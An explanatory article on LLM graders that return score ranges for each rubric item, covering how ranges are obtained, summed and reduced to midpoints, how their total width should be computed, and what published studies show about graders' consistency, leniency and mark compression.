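# Rubric grading by LLMs with score ranges: ranges for each item, midpoint totals and their reliability

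## Rubrics, LLM graders and what a score range is

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists the criteria a piece of work should meet and describes what each level of quality looks like, so that different markers look for the same things. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, theses and oral presentations. Developers of artificial intelligence now use them too, with a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, as the marker. The model reads the rubric and an answer and returns a score. Researchers mostly call such a model an "LLM judge", another term for "LLM grader". Developers use LLM graders to compare AI systems, mark students' work and supply the reward when they train another model.

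The grader usually returns one score for each criterion, such as 7 out of 10, but it can instead return the lowest and highest plausible scores, such as 6 and 8. A program then adds up the low scores and the high scores separately and takes the midpoint of the two totals as the final score. No published experiment appears to test whether this complete procedure makes the final score more trustworthy, so the case for it rests on arithmetic and on experiments with similar procedures.

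A grader using a holistic rubric gives one overall score, while a grader using an analytic rubric scores each of several criteria, or rubric items, separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present a software framework for LLM grading that uses analytic rubrics by default. They argue that separate scores keep a strong impression on one point from affecting the other scores, and let developers see which items the grader marks unreliably. An item may be scored as yes or no, on a set of ordered levels, or with a number of points. Some items count more than others, and some subtract points for mistakes. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, have the model mark each checklist entry 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and combine these marks into a score for each trait of the text.

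### How a grader receives its task and returns a score

The developer writes a prompt containing grading instructions, the rubric or one of its items, and the answer to be graded. The model replies in text, and a program has to find the score in it, so most systems ask for JSON, a format with named fields. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework sends each item to the model in a separate request. For a yes-or-no item, the prompt tells the model to disregard the answer's overall quality and reply with a verdict (met, unmet or cannot assess) and a sentence or two of explanation. For an item with several levels, the prompt also tells the model not to choose a middle option out of uncertainty.

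Software can fail to read a score from the grader's reply, and designers handle this in different ways. OpenAI's *Graders* describes a tool, which the company is now withdrawing, in which the model returns a number along with its reasoning steps. The tool changes a number outside the scale to the nearest end of the scale. It records a reply without a number as 0, which looks the same as the score of a worthless answer. The software in NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge* marks an unreadable reply as missing instead. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark on which five models grade every answer, requires a fixed JSON structure and allows up to three retries.

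Such failures can make a study lose data. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, checked 210 short science answers against ten-entry checklists. Only 180 of the replies contained ten usable verdicts, and two of the fifteen questions dropped out.

### Three meanings of "score range"

In writing on LLM graders, "score range" often means the two ends of the scale. OpenAI's tool has a setting named "range", which the sample code sets to [0, 1]. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the scale range as the highest possible score minus the lowest.

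The phrase can also mean a described band within the scale, such as "7 to 8: good, minor gaps". DeepEval's *G-Eval*, a manual page from a toolkit for testing LLM applications, shows a scale of 0 to 10 with four bands, one of which places answers that are "Correct but missing minor details" between 7 and 9. The grader still returns a single score. (Confusingly, the toolkit's name for one such band is a "Rubric".)

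In its last sense, a score range is an interval that expresses the grader's doubt about the score for one answer, for example that the right score for this item probably lies between 6 and 8. Only this kind of range matters when adding up bounds and taking the middle. The grader picks the two numbers after processing an answer, so they differ from one answer to the next, whereas a developer fixes the scale and its bands before any answer exists.

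NVIDIA's guide uses "range score" to mean a single number between a minimum and a maximum, such as 4 for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, rather than an interval. Its "rubric score" is a label such as "poor" or "excellent", with a description and a value attached. The guide recommends rubric scores over range scores for most tasks, partly because one grader's 7 may be another's 5. This recommendation compares labels with single numbers, neither of which lets a grader express uncertainty, but someone looking for advice on intervals could easily mistake it for a warning against them.

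When graders can't record doubt in a score, they need a rule for resolving it. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a benchmark for the values of AI agents, three psychologists scored the agents' behaviour on a sheet that lists an "Allowed Score Range" for each criterion, which again means the ends of the scale. When in doubt, they were to assign the lower defensible score. On an item worth up to 2 points, a 1 could therefore mean a clear 1 or doubt between 1 and 2, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. An interval would distinguish the two cases as [1,1] and [1,2]. Fractions do this less well. Li and colleagues let their raters use them, on the view that experts use intermediate values to mark levels of certainty, but a 3.5 may equally describe work that is clearly between two levels.

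### A running example

An LLM grader might mark an answer on four items, each worth up to 10 points, and return the ranges [6,8], [4,7], [9,10] and [0,10]. The width of a range is its upper bound minus its lower bound, and its midpoint is the average of the two. The widths here are 2, 3, 1 and 10, and the midpoints are 7, 5.5, 9.5 and 5.

Suppose the fourth item asks for a correct final figure and gives either full marks or none, and the grader cannot tell whether the answer's figure is correct. The only possible scores are 0 and 10, so the range has to be [0,10]. An item on which every score from 0 to 10 seemed possible would get the same range, so a reader cannot tell from the range which kind of doubt the grader had. The midpoint, 5, is a score the item can never receive, but a program that adds up the four items still counts it in full, giving a total range of 19 to 35 points out of 40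 and a midpoint of 27.

### Measures of agreement and error

Evaluating a grader requires measuring how consistent its scores are and how close they are to the correct scores. Researchers usually treat the average of several expert graders' scores as the correct score, which is called the reference score.

One small case illustrates most of the measures. Three answers have reference scores of 4, 6 and 8, and an LLM grader gives them 5, 7 and 9 on each of two passes. For coverage and width, suppose experts award the four items of the running example 7, 8, 9 and 10 points.

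| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | Share of answers that get the same score when the same grader marks them again | 3 of 3, or 100% |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between answers as a share of the total variance in the scores | Grader against experts: 4 / 4.5 = 0.89 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance | Grader against experts: 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 |
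| Mean absolute error | Average distance from the reference score | 1 point |
| Mean squared error | Average of the squared distances from the reference score | 1 |
| Rank correlation | Match between the grader's ordering of the answers and the experts' ordering, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 1 |
| Coverage | Share of ranges that contain the reference score | 3 of 4, or 75%, because 8 lies outside [4,7] |
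| Width | Upper bound minus lower bound, averaged over the ranges | (2 + 3 + 1 + 10) / 4 = 4 points |

The intraclass correlation is the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). In the small case, the differences between answers have a variance of 4, and the constant one-point gap between grader and experts adds 0.5 to the unwanted variance. Subtracting the correlation from 1 gives the share of error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 for one model and interprets this as 23% measurement error.

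The 0.89 in the table is the absolute-agreement version of the coefficient, which counts a constant gap as error. The consistency version ignores such a gap and equals exactly 1 in the small case. Liljequist and colleagues advise calculating both, since a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value is a sign of steady bias.

An intraclass correlation also depends on which answers the grader marked. If the reference scores had been 5, 6 and 7 and the grader's scores 6, 7 and 8, every error would still be one point, but the coefficient would fall to 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, because the scores are closer together. Zhu shows the same effect with KR-20, a related coefficient that measures how consistent the yes-or-no entries of a checklist are with one another. In simulations with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. A low coefficient may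 therefore reflect similar answers more than a poor grader.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between scores for the same answer with the disagreement between any two scores in the data. In the small case, the squared gap is 1 between the two scores for the same answer and averages 7 between any two of the six scores, so alpha is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. Alpha handles any number of graders and tolerates missing scores. By convention, researchers treat values above 0.80 as reliable and 0.667 as the lowest acceptable level. Its weakness, according to the review *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects. All of the disagreement in the small case is bias, but a reader could not tell that from the 0.86. *iRULER* (2026) treats five runs of one model as five raters, so its alpha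 measures how consistently the model repeats its own scores and does not show whether other graders would agree with them.

Mean absolute error and mean squared error part ways when errors are uneven. A grader that is right on two answers and 3 points too high on the third has a mean absolute error of 1, as in the small case, but a mean squared error of 3. The squared version has a further use, because it splits exactly into two parts:

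mean squared error = bias² + variance of the errors

Bias is the average signed error. For the grader that always scores one point too high, the sum is 1 + 0; for the grader with a single large error, it is 1 + 2. To compare errors on different scales, Li and colleagues divide the mean absolute error by the length of the scale, so half a point on a 0–5 scale counts the same as one point on a 0–10 scale.

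Coverage means little without width, because a grader that returned [0,10] for every item on a 0-to-10 scale would reach 100% coverage but give no information about the scores. If the grader attaches a confidence level to its ranges, such as 90%, the ranges are calibrated when 90% of them contain the reference score.

### Reliable and wrong

The grader in the small case gives the same scores on every pass and ranks the answers correctly, but it scores each one a point too high. Averaging a hundred passes would still give 5, 7 and 9. Rao and Callison-Burch explain the general point using a principle from psychometrics, the study of measurement in testing, that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a valid measure.

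In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of the items identical scores across three runs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977. Agreement between the two grader models was much lower, with an alpha of 0.627. Where the two differed, at least one was wrong, and the near-identical scores across runs don't show which was closer to the truth.

LLM graders often err by scoring too high. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, on 100 chatbot conversations. Its scores were 0.17 too high on average on a scale of 0 to 1, although their rank correlation with the reference scores was 0.81. On the 1,080 rubric items that *Agent-ValueBench* checked, the LLM grader matched the human score 91.8% of the time. In the most common disagreement, the model gave a 2 and the psychologists gave a 1.

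For an experiment, Zhu assembled answers from known parts and so had a correct verdict for every checklist entry. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the entries that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present, so its totals out of 10 were 0.46 points too high on average. KR-20 did not reflect this leniency, as it was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct ones.

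## How ranges for each item are obtained and combined into a total

A grader that returns ranges uses the same rubric and grades the same answer as one that returns single scores. The developer changes the instruction and the reply format, and adds a short program that checks the bounds and sums them.

### From the prompt to the total

The developer first decides whether to send the grader one criterion per request or the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did both: in the main runs, each LLM grader handled one criterion per request, and in a second set, it read the whole rubric and returned a verdict on every criterion. The grader can give ranges either way. In the running example, separate requests require four calls instead of one, but they prevent the range for one item from influencing the range for the next.

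A prompt for the second item, the one that received [4,7], might read:

```
Grade the answer below on this criterion only. Ignore its
overall quality.

Criterion: justifies the choice of method (0 to 10 points,
whole numbers only)
10 = names the method and gives reasons specific to the problem
 5 = names the method but gives only general reasons
 0 = names no method

The LLM first lists the passages that support a high score and those that support a low one. It then gives the lowest and highest scores that a careful marker could defend from these passages. If only one score is defensible, the LLM gives it twice.

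Reply in JSON with these fields, in this order:
evidence (text), low (whole number), high (whole number)

Answer: [text of the answer]
```

The reply might be:

```
{"evidence": "Names linear regression and calls it 'widely
used', a general reason. Mentions a steady trend in the data,
which may be meant as a specific reason.",
 "low": 4, "high": 7}
```

The evidence comes first because a language model writes its reply in order, so an explanation placed after the numbers could not affect them. The word "defensible" is easy to follow but vague, so two graders with the same doubt may apply different standards and return ranges of different widths. A developer who wants to test the ranges later can instead ask for bounds that should contain the right score nine times out of ten.

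The program then checks the reply. A fixed format like the one *GIM* requires can guarantee two whole numbers between 0 and 10, but standard JSON schemas cannot compare one field with another, so the program has to check that the lower bound is not above the upper. A reversed pair would not change the final score, because 8 and 6 have the same midpoint as 6 and 8. However, its width would be −2 instead of 2, which would make the total range in the running example 4 points too narrow.

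Scores outside the permitted values also need a rule. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 2,377 student essays, some from a Brazilian exam whose criteria allow only multiples of 40 up to 200. The study changed any other number to the nearest permitted value, rounded ties down and kept a record of the original. Such repairs are riskier with ranges because they can shift the midpoint. For example, cutting [8,12] back to [8,10] lowers the midpoint from 10 to 9. Asking the model again avoids this. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, repeats a request when the reply breaks the required format and reports a failure if the reply remains unreadable.

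The framework by Rao and Callison-Burch offers several ways to treat an item that the grader cannot assess, including counting it as zero and leaving it out of both the score and the maximum. If the program left out the fourth item of the running example, the midpoint would be 22 out of 30, or 73%. A range that covers the whole scale, [0,10], gives the item half marks, so the midpoint would be 27 out of 40, or 67.5%.

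Finally, the program multiplies both bounds of each item by the item's weight and adds the results into a lower and an upper total. Penalty items have negative weights, so their higher bound takes away more points and counts toward the lower total. If an item subtracts up to 5 points and its range is 1 to 3, it contributes −3 to the lower total and −1 to the upper one.

### Four sources of a range

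The prompt above asks the model to state its range, but a developer can also derive one from repeated runs, from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible scores, or from a comparison with human grades.

| Source | Cost for one answer with four items | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model states the range | 4 requests | Text replies |
| Spread of repeated runs | 20 requests, at five runs per item | Text replies that vary from run to run |
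| Probabilities of the score tokens | 4 requests | Access to token probabilities |
| Fitted to human grades | 4 requests, after the fitting | Human-graded examples and usually token probabilities |

**Stated ranges** take the least computation because they add only a few words to each reply, and they work with any model that returns text. However, nothing ties the two numbers to the model's actual errors. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) objects that a model's statements about its own confidence can be overconfident or dishonest. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested ranges around rough numerical estimates instead of grades and found them too narrow.

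**Repeated runs** give a range based on how much the model's scores vary, rather than one the model states. The developer sends the same request several times, collects a single score from each run, and takes the lowest and highest as the range, or first drops a fixed share of scores at each end. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, ran 14 models on 14 grading questions this way, with five runs per answer. They chose the method because it needs no access to a model's internals, and stopped at five runs because many more would cost too much.

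Five runs give only a rough range. If scores varied continuously, a sixth run would have a 4/6 (67%) chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first five. For n runs, the probability is (n − 1)/(n + 1), so it takes 19 runs to reach 90%. Even then, the range predicts only the same model's next score, and the correct score may lie outside it.

The width of a range also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Sunkavalli graded at a temperature of 0.7 and again at 0. The setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation across runs, depending on the model. One model gave identical scores every time at temperature 0, so its ranges would all have had zero width even if its scores were wrong.

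A range can be obtained from **token probabilities** without running the grader repeatedly. A language model writes in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. At the point where the model writes the score, a program can read the probabilities of the permitted scores. Epstein and colleagues add scores to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passes a target. The lowest and highest scores in the set form the range. Suppose a grader gives 5% to a score of 4, 20% to 5, 40% to 6, 25% to 7 and 10% to 8. For a target of 80%, the program adds 6, 7 and 5, which total 85%, and the range is [5,7]. If the grader instead gave 50% to 0 and 45% to 10, as it might for the item on the final figure, a target of 90% would produce [0,10], although the scores in between are very unlikely.

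Many commercial services do not release these probabilities. Epstein and colleagues tested models from three services, and only OpenAI's returned enough of them, for the 20 most likely tokens. Using the probabilities can also take work. Sheng and colleagues had to find the position where each model usually put its rating, and merge tokens with the same meaning, such as "2" and "two". *RubriX* (2026) describes a grader that instead treats the level descriptions as ordered options and returns a probability for each in a single pass, without writing text.

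Using token probabilities to get a range also conflicts with the advice to put the evidence first. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, with and without a short explanation before the score. The explanation cut the average standard deviation of the score probabilities from about 0.8 to 0.3 points (0.103 to 0.039 of the scale). Once the model has written an argument for a 6, the probabilities mostly reflect the uncertainty that remains after that argument, and a different argument might have led to a 7. Repeated runs would capture this variation because the model writes a new explanation each time.

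**Fitted ranges** use human grades to correct for such problems. The developer compares the model's output with human grades on a set of answers, then sets the ranges, usually by conformal prediction, so that they contain the human grade as often as required. Sheng and colleagues' method runs the grader only once per answer, but it needs token probabilities and sets aside half of each dataset for fitting, about 100 graded answers for the smallest datasets and 800 for the largest. Human grading is the main expense, because a rubric with four items needs human grades on all four, and a new rubric needs a new set of graded answers. A developer who needs only the total could fit a range to the total alone.

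Fitting can also adjust a range obtained another way. Epstein and colleagues take a range stated by the model or derived from repeated runs, and move both ends outward by the same amount. This makes the range more likely to contain the right answer. The midpoint stays the same unless an end goes past the limit of the scale, so the adjustment doesn't improve a score based on the midpoint.

### Why the widths drop out of the final score

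Write w for the weight of an item, l for its lower bound and u for its upper bound. With positive weights, the total range is

[sum of w·l, sum of w·u]

and its midpoint is

(sum of w·l + sum of w·u) / 2 = sum of w·(l + u)/2.

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the item midpoints. In the running example, all weights are 1, so the sum is 7 + 5.5 + 9.5 + 5 = 27, the middle of the total range of 19 to 35.

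A program that kept only the four midpoints would therefore reach the same final score. If the grader had been certain that the fourth item deserved 5 points and returned [5,5], the total range would have narrowed to 24–30, but its midpoint would still have been 27. Uncertain items count as much as certain ones of the same weight, because the weight reflects how much an item matters, not how well the grader can judge it.

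Changing an item's range changes the final score unless both ends move the same distance in opposite directions. For example, if the grader lowers the first item's lower bound from 6 to 4 and keeps the upper bound at 8, the item's midpoint falls from 7 to 6 and the final score falls by one point.

The equality also fails when the program does something other than add and multiply. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework, for instance, raises any negative total to zero. Suppose penalties produce a total range of −4 to 6. Its midpoint is 1, but if the program first raises the lower bound to zero, the range becomes 0 to 6 and the midpoint becomes 3. *BenGER* converts totals out of 100 to the German scale of 0 to 18 grade points. If a conversion has uneven steps, the developer has to decide whether to take the midpoint before or after converting.

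A more basic objection, made by Li, Filippov and colleagues, applies to adding scores at all. They argue that grades are ordered labels without comparable distances between them, so arithmetic on them is invalid. For example, the step from 3 to 4 may represent a much larger improvement than the step from 8 to 9. The objection applies to single scores as much as to ranges. A rubric with points addresses it by stipulation, since the rubric's author has decided what each point is worth. Midpoints rely slightly more on that decision, because they treat 5 as exactly halfway between full marks and none.

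The same algebra applies when several models grade one item. In *Robust Conformal Consensus*, Liu (2026) averages three models' lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds, giving more weight to models that have been more reliable. The midpoint of the averaged range is then the weighted average of the three midpoints. Liu rejects two simpler options because a range that covers all the models' ranges tends to be too wide, and one that keeps only their overlap tends to be too narrow. These options also change the score. For the ranges [6,8], [5,7] and [7,10], equal weights give a midpoint of about 7.2, whereas the range that covers all three, [5,10], has a midpoint of 7.5.

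### How wide the total range should be

The summed range of 19 to 35 is 16 points wide, which is the sum of the four items' widths. The total can be 19 only if every item deserves the lowest score in its range, and 35 only if every item deserves the highest. If each item independently has a 5% chance of deserving its lowest score, the chance that all four do is about 6 in a million.

If each item's range is certain to contain the right score, the summed range is certain to contain the right total, and no narrower range is certain to. But the total probably lies within a narrower range, because some items will usually deserve more than their midpoint and others less, and these differences partly cancel.

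Measurement science has a standard rule for such cases. The guide to measurement uncertainty by JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international standards bodies, adds the variances of independent inputs and takes the square root. The US standards institute notes in NIST's *Combined Standard Uncertainty* that people commonly call this the "root-sum-of-squares". If each item's standard deviation is the same fraction of its width, the rule applies to the widths directly:

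width of the total = √(2² + 3² + 1² + 10²) = √114 ≈ 10.7

The resulting range, centred on 27, is about 21.7 to 32.3. If the items are weighted, each width is first multiplied by its weight. The advantage over summing the widths grows with the number of items. For 25 items with ranges 4 points wide, the widths sum to 100, while the root of the sum of their squares is 20.

The calculation assumes that the item errors are independent and symmetric around the midpoints, and that each width represents the same degree of doubt. The narrower range, from 21.7 to 32.3, also isn't certain to contain the right total. It would do so about 94% of the time if every score within an item's range were equally likely, which JCGM recommends assuming when only the bounds are known.

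The fourth item, which can only be worth 0 or 10, shows how much depends on that last assumption. If the figure is wrong, the right total lies between 19 and 25, and if it is correct, between 29 and 35. The final score of 27 falls between these two ranges, so it cannot be right. If both outcomes are equally likely and the other three items behave as before, the errors are still independent and symmetric, but the range from 21.7 to 32.3 contains the right total only about 61% of the time.

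This item contributes 100 of the 114 in the sum of squares, so narrowing the other ranges would hardly help. JCGM advises collecting more data when an input known only by its bounds contributes a large part of the uncertainty. Here, a program could check the figure. If it is correct, the summed range becomes 29 to 35, the midpoint rises to 32, and the root of the sum of squares falls to 3.7 points.

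Independence is the least plausible of the assumptions, because one model marks all the items. If it misreads a passage that matters for two items, both scores err together. *GIM*'s guidelines ask for rubric items whose scores do not depend on one another, which removes overlap between the items but not the habits of the grader. With the same correlation r between the errors of every pair of items, the formula becomes

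width² = sum of the squared widths + 2r × sum of the products of each pair of widths

which for the running example is 114 + 142r.

| Correlation between item errors | Width of the total | Range around 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 | 21.7 to 32.3 |
| 0.16 | 11.7 | 21.2 to 32.8 |
| 0.31 | 12.6 | 20.7 to 33.3 |
| 1 | 16 | 19 to 35 |

The two middle values come from Sunkavalli, who measured the correlation between a grader's scores on different criteria after a statistical model had accounted for essay quality and grader severity. The median correlation was 0.31 when six inexpensive models scored all five criteria in one request, and 0.16 when they scored each criterion in a separate request. These correlations are between variations the statistical model left unexplained, not between errors against a known correct score, so they only suggest the likely size of the effect. Correlations of this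 size would make the total range one or two points wider than under independence, still well short of 16. Negative correlations would make it narrower, for example if a grader credits a passage to one of two items but is unsure which.

A steady bias shifts every answer's score in the same direction, so it does not appear in these correlations. Sunkavalli's most severe model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the Brazilian essays an average of 189 points out of 1,000 below the human marks, or about 38 points on each of five criteria. These errors add up in full in the total, whereas random errors of that size would partly cancel. In the running example, a grader that places every range one point too high raises the final score by 4 points without changing the width of the total range.

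## How consistent LLM graders are with single scores, and whether grading by item helps

A reader cannot tell from a single score how easily the grader could have given a different one. Researchers test this by repeating the same request or by changing something that should not matter, such as the length of the scale.

### Repeating the same request

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve models rate answers to 5,000 prompts. Each model scored each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7, giving one overall score on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 10 without seeing a reference answer. For the most consistent models, including Qwen2.5 70B, 70–80% of ratings matched the most frequent of the ten scores for that answer. For the least consistent, including Prometheus-v2, a small model trained specifically for grading, only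 40–50% did.

Two separate runs agree even less often, because either one can differ from the most frequent score. If every answer had a 75% chance of receiving its most frequent score, two runs would agree on about 60% of the answers.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) examines software that reads tables and revises its output according to a grader's scores. The grader scored 312 outputs, eight successive versions of each of 39 tables, three times each. All three scores were equal for 68.6% of the outputs, but the largest gap between scores for the same output was 25 points. The versions of a table were probably close in quality, so even modest changes in score could reorder them. The same version or versions scored highest in all three rounds for only 16 of the 39 tables.

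Newer models can be much more consistent. In OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a report from a research project led by the University of Cambridge, three models marked the same 100 psychology essays repeatedly over five days, on a scale of 0 to 100. Gemini 3 Flash gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. The tasks and prompts also differed from those of Girrbach and colleagues, so the newer models may explain only part of the difference in consistency.

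When a grader repeats its checks, the verdicts that change can be mostly on doubtful cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict, checked yes-or-no items on chemistry answers five times. About 3% of the verdicts changed at least once, and in all of these cases the average probability of "met" was between 0.4 and 0.6. A range could show doubt on these items. Items with several levels leave more room for change. An LLM grader called Luna repeated its own judgment on 71 of 82 such items.

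How much this matters depends on what the scores are for. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examines Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which an LLM grader compares two systems' answers to each prompt. An unchanged rerun moved the overall result by about one point but changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts. These changes mostly cancel over hundreds of prompts, so a developer comparing two systems would hardly notice them. But when a student is graded on one essay, there are no other scores to offset a change.

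### Changing the scale

On open-ended questions, changing the scoring scale changes how an LLM grader ranks answers or how far apart it places them. Li and colleagues had six models score the items of six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. After converting the scores to a common scale, they calculated the intraclass correlation between each model's three sets of scores. It averaged 0.96 for moral choices and 0.95 for toxic language, but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The lowest value on MT-Bench was 0.48, for the small Mistral 7B.

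Twelve graduate students and the same six models then scored 150 items on each scale. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The average gaps between the two were 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the scale's length, so the 0–5 scale had only a small advantage. Agreement was highest on the 0–10 scale for MT-Bench and on the 0–100 scale for a sentence-similarity benchmark, but each benchmark contributed only 25 items, so chance could explain these reversals. The results support using one scale throughout a project more strongly than they support any particular scale.

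Li and colleagues also varied the temperature for two of the models. Lowering it from 1 to 0.1 should make a grader give the same score more often when it grades the same answer again, but it hardly changed the agreement with the human scores. On the 0–5 scale, the correlation rose from 0.744 to 0.760 for Llama and from 0.782 to 0.810 for Gemini.

### Steady marks that miss the human mark

The three models in the OpRaise study graded consistently, but agreed only moderately with human examiners. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers collected 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had submitted for assessment between 2022 and 2025. They tried prompts ranging from one sentence to a full rubric with information about the usual distribution of marks, and used 153 of the essays to choose the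 best prompt for each model. They then tested these prompts on all 761 essays, including the 153 used to choose them, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new essays.

The researchers combined the three models' marks and compared the result with the examiners' marks. Both marks fell in the same degree band (First, Upper Second, Lower Second, Third or Fail) for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of the Nottingham essays and 35% of the Manchester Metropolitan essays, or about 44% of all the essays. The average difference was 5.2 marks at Cambridge and Nottingham and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan. Most British degree bands are 10 marks wide, so a difference of 5 marks can often move an essay into another band. The researchers suspect that the range of marks explains part of the gap between universities, since it was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan.

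The models agreed more with one another than with the examiners. The intraclass correlation across the three models was 0.91, although all three chose the same band for only 56% of the essays. High agreement between models is weak evidence that their marks are right, because models can make the same mistakes. All three gave higher marks to essays that were longer or had more complex sentences or more varied vocabulary, but these features were almost unrelated to the examiners' marks.

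All the models also squeezed marks toward the middle. Essays that examiners had given 75 received several marks fewer from every model, and essays at 50 received several more. The models and examiners agreed on average in the upper 50s to low 60s. OpRaise measured the squeezing with a compression score, where 1 means that a model's marks are as spread out as the human ones. The scores ranged from 0.47 for Gemini on the Cambridge essays to 0.82 for Claude on the Nottingham essays. Averaging the three models' marks did not correct the error, because all three erred in the same direction. Taking the midpoints of ranges can also squeeze scores, but these models gave single marks, so midpoints were not the cause.

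Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, found an even stronger effect. They had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, then fitted a statistical model that predicts the LLM's mark from the human mark. It predicts an LLM mark of about 66 for an essay that humans gave 50, and about 67 for one they gave 80. This narrowing was greatest when the researchers submitted the essays one after another in the same chat, and smallest when the LLM received only the rubric and a single essay. Starting a new chat for each answer is therefore a simple precaution.

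Some of this pattern would appear with any second marker. A single academic marked each bioscience essay, so some of the top essays probably owed their marks partly to a generous marker, and another person would tend to mark them lower. Random differences between markers also spread human marks out, so even a perfectly accurate grader would have a compression score below 1. If OpRaise's score is a ratio of standard deviations, such a grader would score 0.82 when a third of the variance in the human marks is noise, which is plausible for essays. A score of 0.47 would require 78% of the variance to be noise, which is much less plausible.

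Scores sometimes cluster near the top of the scale rather than in the middle. In the study by Girrbach and colleagues, some models gave even the worse of two answers an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. This clustering produced many ties. On the 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4 preferred in 50.1% of the pairs and gave both answers the same score in another 42.5%. On the 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1%.

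### What averaging over items can achieve

A forum post, *Making LLM Graders Consistent*, proposes a way to make grading more consistent without using ranges. The LLM first writes one or two dozen criteria, then uses the same criteria for every text. It scores each criterion from 1 to 10, ideally in separate requests, and a program averages the scores. The post argues that this average will vary less than a single overall score, and that the choice of criteria affects accuracy but has little effect on consistency. The post contains no data, so the claim needs to be tested against arithmetic and other people's experiments.

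Suppose a rubric has n items of equal weight, the error on each has variance s², and the errors on any two items have correlation r. The sum of the errors then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = s² [r + (1 − r)/n]

If item errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance of their mean falls to s²/n. With r = 0.3 and 12 items, it falls only to 0.36 s², so the typical error is still 60% as large as for one item. Adding items reduces the (1 − r)s²/n term of the variance but not the rs² term.

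| Number of items | r = 0 | r = 0.16 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% of s² | 37% | 48% |
| 12 | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| 24 | 4% | 20% | 33% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 16% | 30% |

Using two dozen criteria, the forum post's upper figure, would thus take twice as much grading as using one dozen and, at r = 0.3, would reduce the variance by only another 3% of s².

A correlation of 0.3 is plausible but far from certain. On two sets of essays, the median correlations for Sunkavalli's models were 0.19 and 0.37. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.58 for individual models and from 0.36 to 0.59 for trained human raters. The human correlations fell to between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model used human scores alone, so the estimate depends heavily on how a researcher separates a grader's errors from the quality of the essay. For 12 items, correlations between 0.07 and 0.58 would leave 15%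 to 62% of the variance.

The formula covers two kinds of error that behave differently when the grading is repeated. Some errors come from the random choice of words and change with every run. When each item has its own request, these choices are independent, so this part of the variance falls to 1/n. Other errors may recur on every run and on several items at once, such as when a model misunderstands an argument or favors long sentences. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs to rate the language of second-language speakers, makes the same distinction. Averaging over several prompts or models can remove the effect that a particular prompt and model have on an answer's score, but averaging more runs cannot, because that effect stays the same across runs.

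For example, suppose the error on each item has a variance of 4, half of it random and half lasting. If the lasting errors have a correlation of 0.6 between items, the combined errors have a correlation of 0.3. Averaging 12 items reduces the random variance from 2 to 0.17, but the lasting variance only to 1.27. If the grading were repeated, the average would typically vary by about 0.4 points, while its lasting error would typically be about 1.1 points. A developer who checked only the repeat agreement would miss the lasting error.

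If a single overall score started with the same errors as an item, averaging 12 runs of it would also cut the random part to 0.17 but leave the lasting part at 2. Grading by item may therefore work better than repetition, because some of the lasting errors cancel between items. The forum post's comparison depends on whether an overall score does start with the same errors, which is an open question.

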